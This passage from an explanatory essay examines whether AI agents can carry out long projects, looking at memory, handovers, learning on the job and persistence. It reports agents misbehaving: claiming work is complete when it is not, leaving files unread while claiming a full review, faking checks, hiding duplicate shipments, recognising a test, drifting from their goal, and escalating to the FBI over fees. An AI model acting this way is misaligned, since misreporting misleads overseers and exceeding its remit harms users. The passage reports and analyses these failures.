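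Longer notes might not have helped. The organisers mention a separate study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. When people also tried to pass on a theory of why a strategy worked, the next person could do worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged experimenting.

A simple model shows how reading can limit a relay. Suppose the notes take 5% as long to read as the work they describe took to do. After 200 minutes of useful work, a new player needs ten minutes to read them and has no time left. In general, if each shift lasts s and reading takes a fraction a of the time already worked, total useful work W changes from one shift to the next like this:

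W(next) = W + s − aW

Progress stops as W approaches s/a. The limits for two lengths of shift are:

| Shift length | Notes take 5% as long to read | Notes take 1% as long to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 hours | 17 hours |
| 8 hours | 160 hours | 800 hours |

With eight-hour shifts and the longer notes, the relay would stop after about a working month. Shorter notes or longer shifts would raise this limit but not remove it. To remove it, players would have to keep the reading from growing with the project. They could throw out notes that no longer matter or find the relevant ones without reading the rest, and AI agents do both.

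### How agents carry work past the context window

Developers measure a context window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop at its office and gave it tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would have been too long for the window.

The simplest scaffold drops the oldest text. A more careful one has the model summarise the earlier text and continue from the summary. Summaries tend to lose reasons and rejected options. An agent building the payroll system might note that the system stores salaries in pennies but leave out the rounding errors that led to that choice. It might also record a guess as a checked fact.

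The losses build up if the agent summarises its own summaries. If each round keeps 95% of the details that will matter later, 36% are left after 20 rounds. Details the agent uses every day would probably survive better, while something it won't need until April might disappear early.

An agent can avoid repeated summarising by writing decisions, test results and a list of remaining work to files. A file stays exactly as the agent wrote it, so it goes out of date if the project changes and the agent doesn't update it. The agent may also never open it again.

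Once there are too many notes to read, the agent has to search them. Some searches look for exact words, and others compare meanings. To compare meanings, the software turns the query and each note into lists of numbers, a and b, and ranks the notes by:

similarity = (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about similar things. A search for "change how salaries are stored" should find the note about pennies. But an agent that sees no reason to search will miss the note, however good the search software is. Angie got around this with a calendar, and a scaffold can do the same with scheduled reminders.

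Finally, the scaffold can start a fresh copy of the model, with an empty window, and give it the task description and the notes. The new copy has all the old one's skills but, like the next player in the relay, lacks any information the old copy left out of the notes, such as the fact that one test sometimes fails for harmless reasons. A fresh start can also help, because the new copy is less likely to continue a mistaken line of reasoning that filled the old one's window.

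Agents can read far more per shift than Ought's players could. A ten-page document takes up less than 1% of a million-token window. By the relay formula, an agent with a window that size could work for 100 million tokens before its notes filled the window, if the notes were 1% as long as the work.

However, a model may use the text in a large window poorly. The Graphwalks test fills the window with a long list of links between items. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, the blogger thezvi reports that, with about a million tokens of text, Opus 4.6 scored 72% at finding the items linked directly to a given one, but 39% at following chains of links. Understanding a long project is often more like the second task.

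### Breakdowns at the vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the AI-testing company Andon Labs, tested whether agents could keep a simple business going. Each agent had $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could save as much as it liked in three kinds of note store. Most models had five runs of up to 2,000 messages each.

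Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But in its worst run, Claude sold nothing. It assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and when it could not stock the machine, it announced that the business was closing. It then noticed that its account was still being charged the daily fee and reported this to the FBI as a crime. Several other models failed similarly, taking the expected delivery date as proof of delivery. A person could have waited for the email confirming delivery.

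Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because their context windows had filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average number of days until sales stopped with the average number until the window was full. The correlation was 0.167, so they concluded that a growing input could not by itself explain the breakdowns.

That low correlation depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, although its window took 111 days to fill. Its average and worst scores are identical, which suggests the figures come from only one run. The correlation for the other eight models is 0.81. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled, three of them less than a week after.

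The higher correlation doesn't show that full windows caused the breakdowns either. A model that sends few messages per simulated day takes longer to fill its window and also has more days to sell things, so the two figures would tend to rise together anyway.

Backlund and Petersson got better evidence by changing the size of the context window. They ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows. The failures also suggest that forgetting was not the main problem. The agents usually went wrong over a recent delivery, and the email about it was probably still in the window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window took 51 days to fill on average, so it usually held several weeks of history.

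The note stores made little visible difference. Claude wrote a long summary every day and never reread them, though writing them may have helped it reason. The human tester wrote down things worth looking up later, such as suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. GPT-4o mini used its notes about equally often with small and large context windows. All the agents had the stores, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without them.

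### Running a business for a simulated year

The breakdowns have since become much rarer in the best models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year. It has better tools for notes and reminders, suppliers who try to cheat, and late deliveries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs had already written in February, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence. Both the models and the note tools had changed since the first version, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better notes.

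In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs remarks that models still misremember prices all the time. It therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure. An agent can evidently trade steadily for a year without remembering every number accurately. Notes can also preserve bad decisions. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

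The best agents still make much less money than a skilled person might. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result, though nobody seems to have earned that much in a full run. *MerchantBench* compares agents with actual people. Its agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days and have to revisit earlier decisions when the results of an order come in late. The best of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average assets.

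Memory may explain part of that gap, but agents also lose money for other reasons. In *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on a network of vending machines, four out of five did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock. Such rules typically use recent sales and stock levels and don't require remembering why anyone made a decision months ago, so better memory alone probably wouldn't have let the agents match them.

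Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model recognised the test and recalled details of the original paper. The model also suspected that suppliers and customers were not real, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

### Can written records replace memory?

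People forget too, and on long projects they depend on documents, calendars and old emails. An agent can keep every message and every version of its code, word for word, so its memory of a decision made in January need not fade or change by June. In software, the program and its tests also preserve much of what the builder understood. A fresh copy of the agent that can't remember writing a function can read it, run it and see what it does.

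People who think records aren't enough can point out that whoever writes them has to guess what will matter later. The payroll program would show that salaries are in pennies, but it wouldn't show the three simpler designs the agent tried and abandoned, or the client's passing remark that the company might expand to Japan, where the currency has no pennies. An agent that keeps its full history can still find the remark, but only if it thinks to look. A person who was in the meeting might remember it without trying when somebody mentioned Japan.

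An agent with complete records can still misinterpret them. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described an agent that managed a real café in Stockholm. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours, it looked through past sales, found none outside those hours and concluded that the hours were ideal, although the café had never opened at any other time. The agent already had the relevant sales history, so a better memory would not have prevented the mistake, though a person who had closed the café each evening would have been less likely to make it.

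Written records seem more likely to be enough when a project's results are easy to inspect, because an agent can rebuild most of what it needs from the work itself. The long vending-machine runs suggest that notes and a limited context window can be enough for a year of fairly repetitive decisions. Records are less likely to be enough if the project depends on what a client meant or why a team rejected an idea. Angie's career is encouraging here, but she had colleagues who remembered those things.

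An agent that hands over often also needs very reliable notes. If it hands over to a fresh copy once per working day, it makes about 250 handovers a year. If each handover has a 0.1% chance of ruining the project by losing information, the agent has a 78% chance of finishing the year without such a loss. If the risk is 1%, that chance falls to 8%. An engineer who stays on the project runs this risk far less often.

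Researchers could measure how much memory loss affects an agent's work by running the same agent on the same months-long projects with its own notes, with no notes, and with its complete history available to search. They could also replace half of a group of human engineers midway through a project with equally skilled newcomers, who would get only the written records. If the newcomers took weeks to catch up and a fresh copy of the agent took minutes, the agent's notes would be doing most of what the engineers' memories did. The researchers would also have to check the quality of the finished work, because a fresh copy may start at once without detecting that it lacks information it needs.

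## Learning on the job

Engineers usually learn more about a project as they work on it, and do the work better, while perfect records would only let them keep what they already knew. Someone who starts building a payroll system knowing little about tax may understand the rules well enough after six months to spot a problem they would have missed in the first week.

Learning on the job could weaken the analogy because people may finish year-long projects with skills they didn't have at the start. An agent that matched a human engineer's skill on the first day but never improved might fall behind long before the end.

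Suppose an engineer has a 10% risk of ruining the project in the first month, and each month of experience cuts the monthly risk by 30%. Two agents never learn, so their monthly risk stays the same throughout:

| Worker | Survives one month | Survives one year | Survives ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer, 10% risk at first, learns | 90% | 71% | 71% |
| Agent with a constant 10% risk | 90% | 28% | practically zero |
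| Agent with a constant 5% risk | 95% | 54% | 0.2% |

The second agent would beat the engineer in a one-month trial but do worse over a year. To match the engineer over a year, it would need a monthly risk below 3%. The numbers are invented, but the engineer's risk falls as the threshold claim requires, so fast that extra length hardly matters. Learning on the job may cause that fall.

Supporters of the analogy can reply that competence includes the ability to learn, and AI Futures Project lists learning new skills among the abilities that people use on long projects. The reply is fair for people, since an employer who watches someone for a week also sees how quickly they learn. METR's tasks are a poorer test of learning, because METR designed them to need very little project context, which is what an experienced worker knows about a project beyond the task description. An agent could reach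 a long horizon on these tasks without showing that it can learn a job.

### The same repairs by maintainers and newcomers

In a side experiment, METR compared experienced workers with newcomers on its own software. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests for a repair or change) from an internal code repository and split one that contained two unrelated jobs, which made six tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt the same work. Maintainers then scored the results from 0 (wrong and in need of a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to use).

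| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Contractor's time as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 6 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 minutes | none given | – | – |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slight variant | 1 | 14 |
| Issue 10 | 20 minutes | none given | – | – |
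| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

In Kwa and colleagues' summary, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI agents on the tasks and found that the contractors' times predicted the agents' results better than the maintainers' times. For example, issue 11 only required simple comments in 10 files and took a maintainer five minutes, but no agent completed it in about 30 attempts.

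METR's formula shows roughly how much better the contractors' times fit. The table below uses each agent's horizon on the main task suite (9, 29 and 39 minutes) and the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example. It covers the four tasks that have both a maintainer's and a contractor's time.

| Agent | Average score | Success predicted from maintainers' times | Success predicted from contractors' times |
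| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 56% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 76% | 28% |
| o1 | 43% | 80% | 33% |

The scores include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates, and they cover only four tasks. Still, the contractors' times are much closer for all three agents. A manager told that an agent has a one-hour horizon should picture an hour of a newcomer's work, which might take the code's maintainer five minutes.

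The multiples may exaggerate how much being a newcomer matters on long projects. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks more like a fixed amount of time to get started than a general slowness. If newcomers were always 16 times slower, Issue 8 would have taken the contractor more than five hours. It took under two, although the solution still needed changes.

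A second comparison by Kwa and colleagues gave a similar result. It used repairs to open-source software for which other annotators had already estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code would need. METR's baseliners, who were new to the code, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs rated at under 15 minutes. They took between two and three hours on each of two repairs rated at one to four hours, so their disadvantage had almost disappeared on the longer jobs.

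A newcomer who loses an hour or two at the start of a month-long project can easily make up the time. But these comparisons mostly concern finding one's way around a codebase, so they provide little evidence about knowledge that takes months to acquire. Some of the maintainers' advantage may also have come from greater skill at that kind of programming.

The agents already knew the tools and statistical terms that some contractors had to look up, but they struggled with the wider context of a real codebase, which a maintainer learns on the job.

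### Why METR chose one month

Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as the milestone for their forecasts for two reasons. First, Ngo believes that an AI able to outperform experts given a month would be better than people at work such as founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees take about a month to become useful, so an agent that could handle a month-long task might be able to spend a month learning how a company works and then take on jobs that need an insider's knowledge.

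Onboarding can last "from a few weeks to more than a year", according to a 2019 article that Kwa and colleagues cite, written by Dave Zielinski for a human-resources magazine. Kwa and colleagues add that employees often become useful midway through.

People also keep improving after they become useful, though more slowly. A common approximation for repeated work is that each doubling of experience cuts the time needed by a fixed percentage:

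T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(n) is the time taken on the nth repetition, and b measures how fast the worker learns. If each doubling of the number of repetitions cuts the time per repetition by 20%, b is about 0.32. The hundredth repetition then takes 23% as long as the first, and the thousandth takes 11%. Most of the improvement comes early, but a worker who stopped learning after a hundred repetitions would be about half as fast as one who continued to a thousand.

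METR's argument for the milestone has a gap, because an agent could reach a one-month horizon on self-contained test tasks and still be bad at learning how a company works, which those tasks don't require. The agent would also have to retain what it learns. An employee who needs 167 hours to settle in spends about 8% of the first year on it, but an agent that forgot everything at the end of each month would never get past settling in. If the agent could relearn everything in an hour by reading, though, forgetting would matter very little.

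### Do agents need lasting learning?

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained after a model's release. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI cannot do the work of real employees without continual learning. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. The models did these jobs about half as well as Patel wanted, and there was no good way to help them improve. Patel's human editors became excellent by noticing many small things about the audience and about their own mistakes.

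Patel compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement was lost by the next session. Summaries didn't reliably preserve what a model had learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an optimisation that had taken effort to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

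Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as well as a person does. The test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

The saxophone comparison works best for skills that nobody can put into words. It is less convincing for office work because a model, unlike the next student, who has never held a saxophone, has practised a huge number of similar jobs in training. If the model already has the skill and lacks only some facts about the job, written instructions may be enough.

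Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took roughly that position on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. It can read the codebase into its context window and learn at once what might take a new engineer six months. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, and most other jobs have nothing like it.

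Amodei thought an agent could learn the video editor's job in a similar way, by studying old interviews, past edits and audience reactions, and asking Patel and the staff questions. Amodei described learning from the context window as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. Amodei thought this kind of learning, together with broad training, might be enough for AI to match the best human experts in most fields, but wasn't sure.

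If a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful text a day, a million-token context window fills up in 33 working days. Six months of work would need nearly 4 million tokens. Amodei called longer windows an engineering problem and said that nothing fundamental prevents them. Patel pointed out that people report worse results when models process very long texts, and Amodei attributed this partly to training on shorter ones. The calculation includes only what somebody has written down, but an editor also learns from watching Patel react to a rough cut.

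The online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the argument that AI agents need not learn on the job the way humans do. Engineers built aeroplanes without working out flapping flight, and large context windows with good retrieval might similarly replace lasting changes to the model. The model would not change during a project, so any improvement would have to come from the material it was given to read.

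Developers can also retrain a model on records of recent work. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a significant loss of performance in areas the model had already learned. A model retrained on one company's payroll code might get worse at other programming. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, called the problem "totally curable" in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. A developer could also use retraining to combine what thousands of copies of a model had learned in different jobs, an advantage that people lack.

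An agent that isn't retrained on its project may still improve during a long one if its developer releases a better model. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, an agent that switches to each new model would end a calendar year with a horizon nearly seven times as long as at the start. The upgrades would make it better at programming in general, but they wouldn't give it knowledge specific to the project, such as why the client rejected the first design.

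In a December 2025 essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI companies' spending is evidence against the view that AGI is close. The companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel concluded that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not close.

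That leaves out the possibility Amodei was describing, that practice on enough programs makes a model good at using unfamiliar ones. If so, the training is expensive but not pointless, and the model may need only a manual and some notes when it starts a new job.

The two also disagree about timing. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning by early 2028. Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. But in a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he said that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

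### How much agents gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of learning on the job. It gives agents sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the problems. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. It gets 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

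Asawa and colleagues ran each agent twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without)/(maximum score − score without)

An agent that uses 12 of its 15 queries when starting afresh scores 0.2, the share it saves. If experience cuts this to 9 queries, it scores 0.4, and its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. That is about what the best agent achieved on average across the six fields:

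| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code, which summarises when necessary | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Automatic retrieval of saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Full history in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% |
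| Notepad that the model maintains | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| "Playbook" updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
| Notepad that the model maintains | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the whole history works better than special memory systems. It did work better than the playbook, and better than the notepads with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with GPT-5.4, automatic retrieval did as well, and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better, with a gain of 9.4% against 6.2%. The margins of error are wide, up to 9 points either way. Opus 4.7 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 but gained no more from experience, which suggests that general competence and learning on the job don't necessarily improve together.

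Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the disease-outbreak task they learned almost nothing, apparently because spurious correlations in the data misled them. A new employee can make both mistakes. Experts confirmed that the tasks were realistic and learnable, but there are no scores for people on the same sequences, so we can't say how far behind people the agents are.

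The sequences contain only tens of problems, far fewer than an employee meets in six months. Asawa and colleagues tested no methods that change the model itself, and the models they tested are older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer public results are scarce. Epoch AI runs experiments on whether models improve over repeated playthroughs of a game, but as of September 2026 it was analysing the results internally and not publishing the charts. In late 2026, agents therefore seem to learn continually through the context window, but only weakly, and there is little public evidence that they can learn lastingly by changing the model as they work.

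### When mistakes breed mistakes

An agent's experience can also make it worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

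The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the decline.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented answers were all correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, presumably because the text had grown long, but the largest models were nearly perfect. Adding errors made all of these models less accurate, including the largest. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

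Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. In reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the record, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also didn't refer to their earlier answers when reasoning. Removing the history helped the other models too, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

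Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice, though they didn't test any. The difference adds up quickly. For a task of 100 steps where any error is fatal, these are the chances of success for three workers who all start at 99% accuracy per step:

| Accuracy over the 100 steps | Chance of no errors |
| --- | --- |
| Falls steadily to 95% | 5% |
| Stays at 99% | 37% |
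| Rises steadily to 99.9% | 58% |

The best current agents all reason before acting, so the problem in the first row is probably less of a worry than it was. Adding numbers is also much simpler than real work, where an agent can often go back and fix an error. But the reasoning models' accuracy only held steady, while a practised worker's accuracy rises. An agent with constant accuracy still has a finite horizon if it can't repair its mistakes.

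The remedy also conflicts with learning on the job. The reasoning models may have avoided repeating their mistakes by ignoring what they had done before, which is fine for adding numbers. But an engineer who finds in May that a decision from January was wrong has to look back at it, work out why it seemed right, and check what else depends on it.

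## Motivation and persistence

An engineer who remembers everything about a project and knows how to do the rest may still not finish it, because the work has become dull or something else looks more appealing. If people mostly fail at long projects for reasons like these, an AI agent that never gets bored could handle longer projects than an equally skilled person.

### What delay does to people

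Psychologists have mostly studied this problem as procrastination. Steel (2007), in *The Nature of Procrastination*, defines it as voluntarily putting off something you intended to do, even though you expect to be worse off for the delay. Steel pooled 691 correlations from 216 works. Some of the averages are:

| Trait or attitude | Correlation with procrastination |
| --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | −0.62 |
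| Self-control | −0.58 |
| Distractibility | 0.45 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.41 |
| Finding tasks unpleasant | 0.40 |
| Proneness to boredom | 0.40 |
| Confidence in one's own ability | −0.38 |
| Intelligence or aptitude | 0.03 |
| How hard people intend to work | −0.03 |

Procrastinators intend to work about as hard as other people but do less of what they intend, and the gap widens the further ahead they plan. The correlation with conscientiousness is partly circular, because conscientiousness questionnaires include statements such as "Before working, I waste time". Most participants were students describing themselves, and the correlations are with putting work off, not with failing to finish a long project.

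Steel explains the pattern with a formula for how attractive a task is at a given moment:

utility = (E × V)/(Γ × D)

E is the person's expectation of success, V is the value of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and Γ is how sensitive the person is to delay. People do whatever has the highest utility at the time. In Steel's example, a student receives an essay assignment on 15 September that is due on 15 December. The reward for socialising is immediate, so socialising has higher utility than writing the essay until 3 December, 12 days before the deadline.

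The formula implies that length alone can make a capable person fail. Suppose finishing a job is worth 100, the chance of success is 80%, Γ is 1, and another activity with a utility of 5 is always available. The person will work on the job only when 80/D is more than 5, which means in the last 16 days. They would work steadily on a two-week job but ignore a year-long one for over 11 months. If the reward grew in proportion to the length, they would start either job immediately. The risk is greatest when a long project offers a single reward of ordinary size at the end, as a doctoral thesis might.

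Weak persistence plausibly explains why many theses and personal projects are abandoned. It explains less about large IT and construction projects, which often go wrong because of unrealistic estimates or faults that spread from one part to another.

The near-zero correlation with intelligence is a problem for the human analogy, which is based on the idea that general competence gets people through long work. If finishing often depends on persistence, an agent could become much more intelligent without getting any better at finishing. Competence may still help indirectly, since people who are confident they can do a task put it off less.

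### If agents don't get bored

Suppose an engineer has a 3% chance each month of giving up on a project for reasons unrelated to ability. The engineer then has a 69% chance of still working on it after a year, and a chance of under 3% after ten years. An agent with the same skills that never gave up would lose no projects this way, so a forecast based on the human record would underestimate the agent.

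Some things that affect human effort don't seem to affect models. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people try, such as counting the zeros in a table. Promising money for each correct answer had no detectable effect. But each task needed only one short answer, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would keep going for days.

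Tedium affects which tasks models choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between a list of items and one twice as long, then do the one they had chosen. Some lists were tedious, such as temperatures to convert, and others were creative, such as crossword clues to write. When tedious and creative lists required the same amount of text, models usually chose the short list more often if the work was tedious. The correlation between this preference and general capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among nine that don't reason, though the latter could be due to chance.

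Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models feel anything. Employers don't normally offer an agent the choice of doing half a job, but on long projects an agent often has to decide for itself how many files to read or tests to run, and it can cut the tedious part short.

### Stopping early and reporting success

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. OpenAI's o1 abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of its 32 failures, compared with 8 of 31 for the older GPT-4. It repeated a failed action in only 2 of its failures, compared with 12 for GPT-4. But o1's failures were on harder tasks, because it could do the easier ones, so the figures don't show that it gave up sooner than GPT-4 on the same work.

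Those models are long out of date, but agents still stop early. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine recent models 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. The agents had two to four hours for each step. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. A sample of the agents' final reports shows how the failed steps ended:

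| Final report on a failed step | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Says the step is complete and names no problem | 52% |
| Names failing checks or missing features, but stops anyway | 26% |
| No final report | 19% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

Agents that named problems and stopped anyway had a median of 66 minutes left. Their reports of success were also poor evidence of success. Overall, 65% of steps failed, as did 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without naming a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did better: 43% of its steps failed overall, as did 26% of those it reported as complete.

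Agents sometimes skip work that they could easily do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, counting a file as read if the agent saw even one line. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

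Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the same habit in everyday use, mostly on larger or harder tasks. Sometimes the agent has done nearly all the work. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests but saved its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done".

Agents' failures do not seem to come simply from a lack of persistence. *Reveree* (2026) tested whether telling agents to keep going helps with reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. OpenAI's agent Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, but a prompt telling it not to give up turned only 10–15% of those failures into successes. Agents that failed typically understood the program's overall structure but not the details they needed.

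Zeng and colleagues also found that passing and failing sessions on the same step lasted about equally long. The main difference was that passing agents checked their work against an independent standard, whereas failing agents usually stopped once their work passed the supplied tests or tests they had written themselves. An agent that has misread the instructions will write tests that confirm the misreading, and working longer doesn't help it notice the mistake.

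Most failures in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) came from running out of time rather than from stopping early. In 14 runs, though, the agent stopped with plenty of time left after earning at least three quarters of the available score.

### Holding on to the goal

Motivation keeps people from giving up, and it also guides their work. Someone who wants a payroll system to work remembers that goal for months, notices when the system is good enough to launch, and spends more time on the tax rules than on the colour of the buttons. An agent needs some other way to keep to the goal, recognise when the work is good enough, and set priorities.

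An agent's instructions keep its goal fixed, but the agent has to keep recognizing that it hasn't finished carrying them out. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a multi-stage research task that Qwen 3.7 Max ended after about 65 seconds. The agent had written a hypothesis but run no experiments, and it announced that it was ready for the next instruction.

Over longer runs, an agent can also drift towards a different goal. Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), tested agents in runs of more than 100,000 tokens and found some drift in all of them. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio and had to maximise profit or minimise emissions, while receiving messages that pressed it to do the opposite.

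In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Over 30 steps, only the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably from the goal of maximising profit. They then had the other models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction. Others recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

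These runs were short compared with a month's work, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The result still matters for long projects, because an agent that hands its work to fresh copies of itself passes on a record of past decisions along with the instructions. If one copy misunderstands the goal, later copies may repeat the mistake. Clearer instructions helped GPT-5-mini a lot but made little difference to most of the other models, so a scaffold that only repeats the goal may not be enough.

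### Knowing when to stop

People often stop when the result satisfies them. An agent relies on the model's own judgement to decide when to stop, and this works much better when something outside the model can contradict it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that programming agents overlooked their mistakes when reasoning in 76% of cases, but still solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. On open-ended scientific work without automatic checks, some agents filled gaps with placeholders or faked a passing check.

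The scaffold can also give an agent a signal to stop that has nothing to do with whether the work is finished. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks prematurely as it approached the limit of its context window, a habit some people call "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier text was not enough to stop this, so Anthropic had the scaffold start a fresh copy with an empty window.

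Other agents don't stop when they should. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move through a space and act on objects in it. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 attempts, but in 201 of those it never reported that it had done so and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times.

Boredom and frustration are useful because they push people to drop work that isn't succeeding. An agent without them may continue a hopeless attempt even when it has good evidence of failure. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Doomed from the Start* that simple classifiers using a model's internal activity could predict failure from the first round of a task, well before it showed in the agent's behaviour.

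*BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ends a run as soon as the model classifies the task as impossible. The rule saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That trade-off is worthwhile if an attempt is easy to repeat, but less so eight months into a year-long project.

### Where the effort goes

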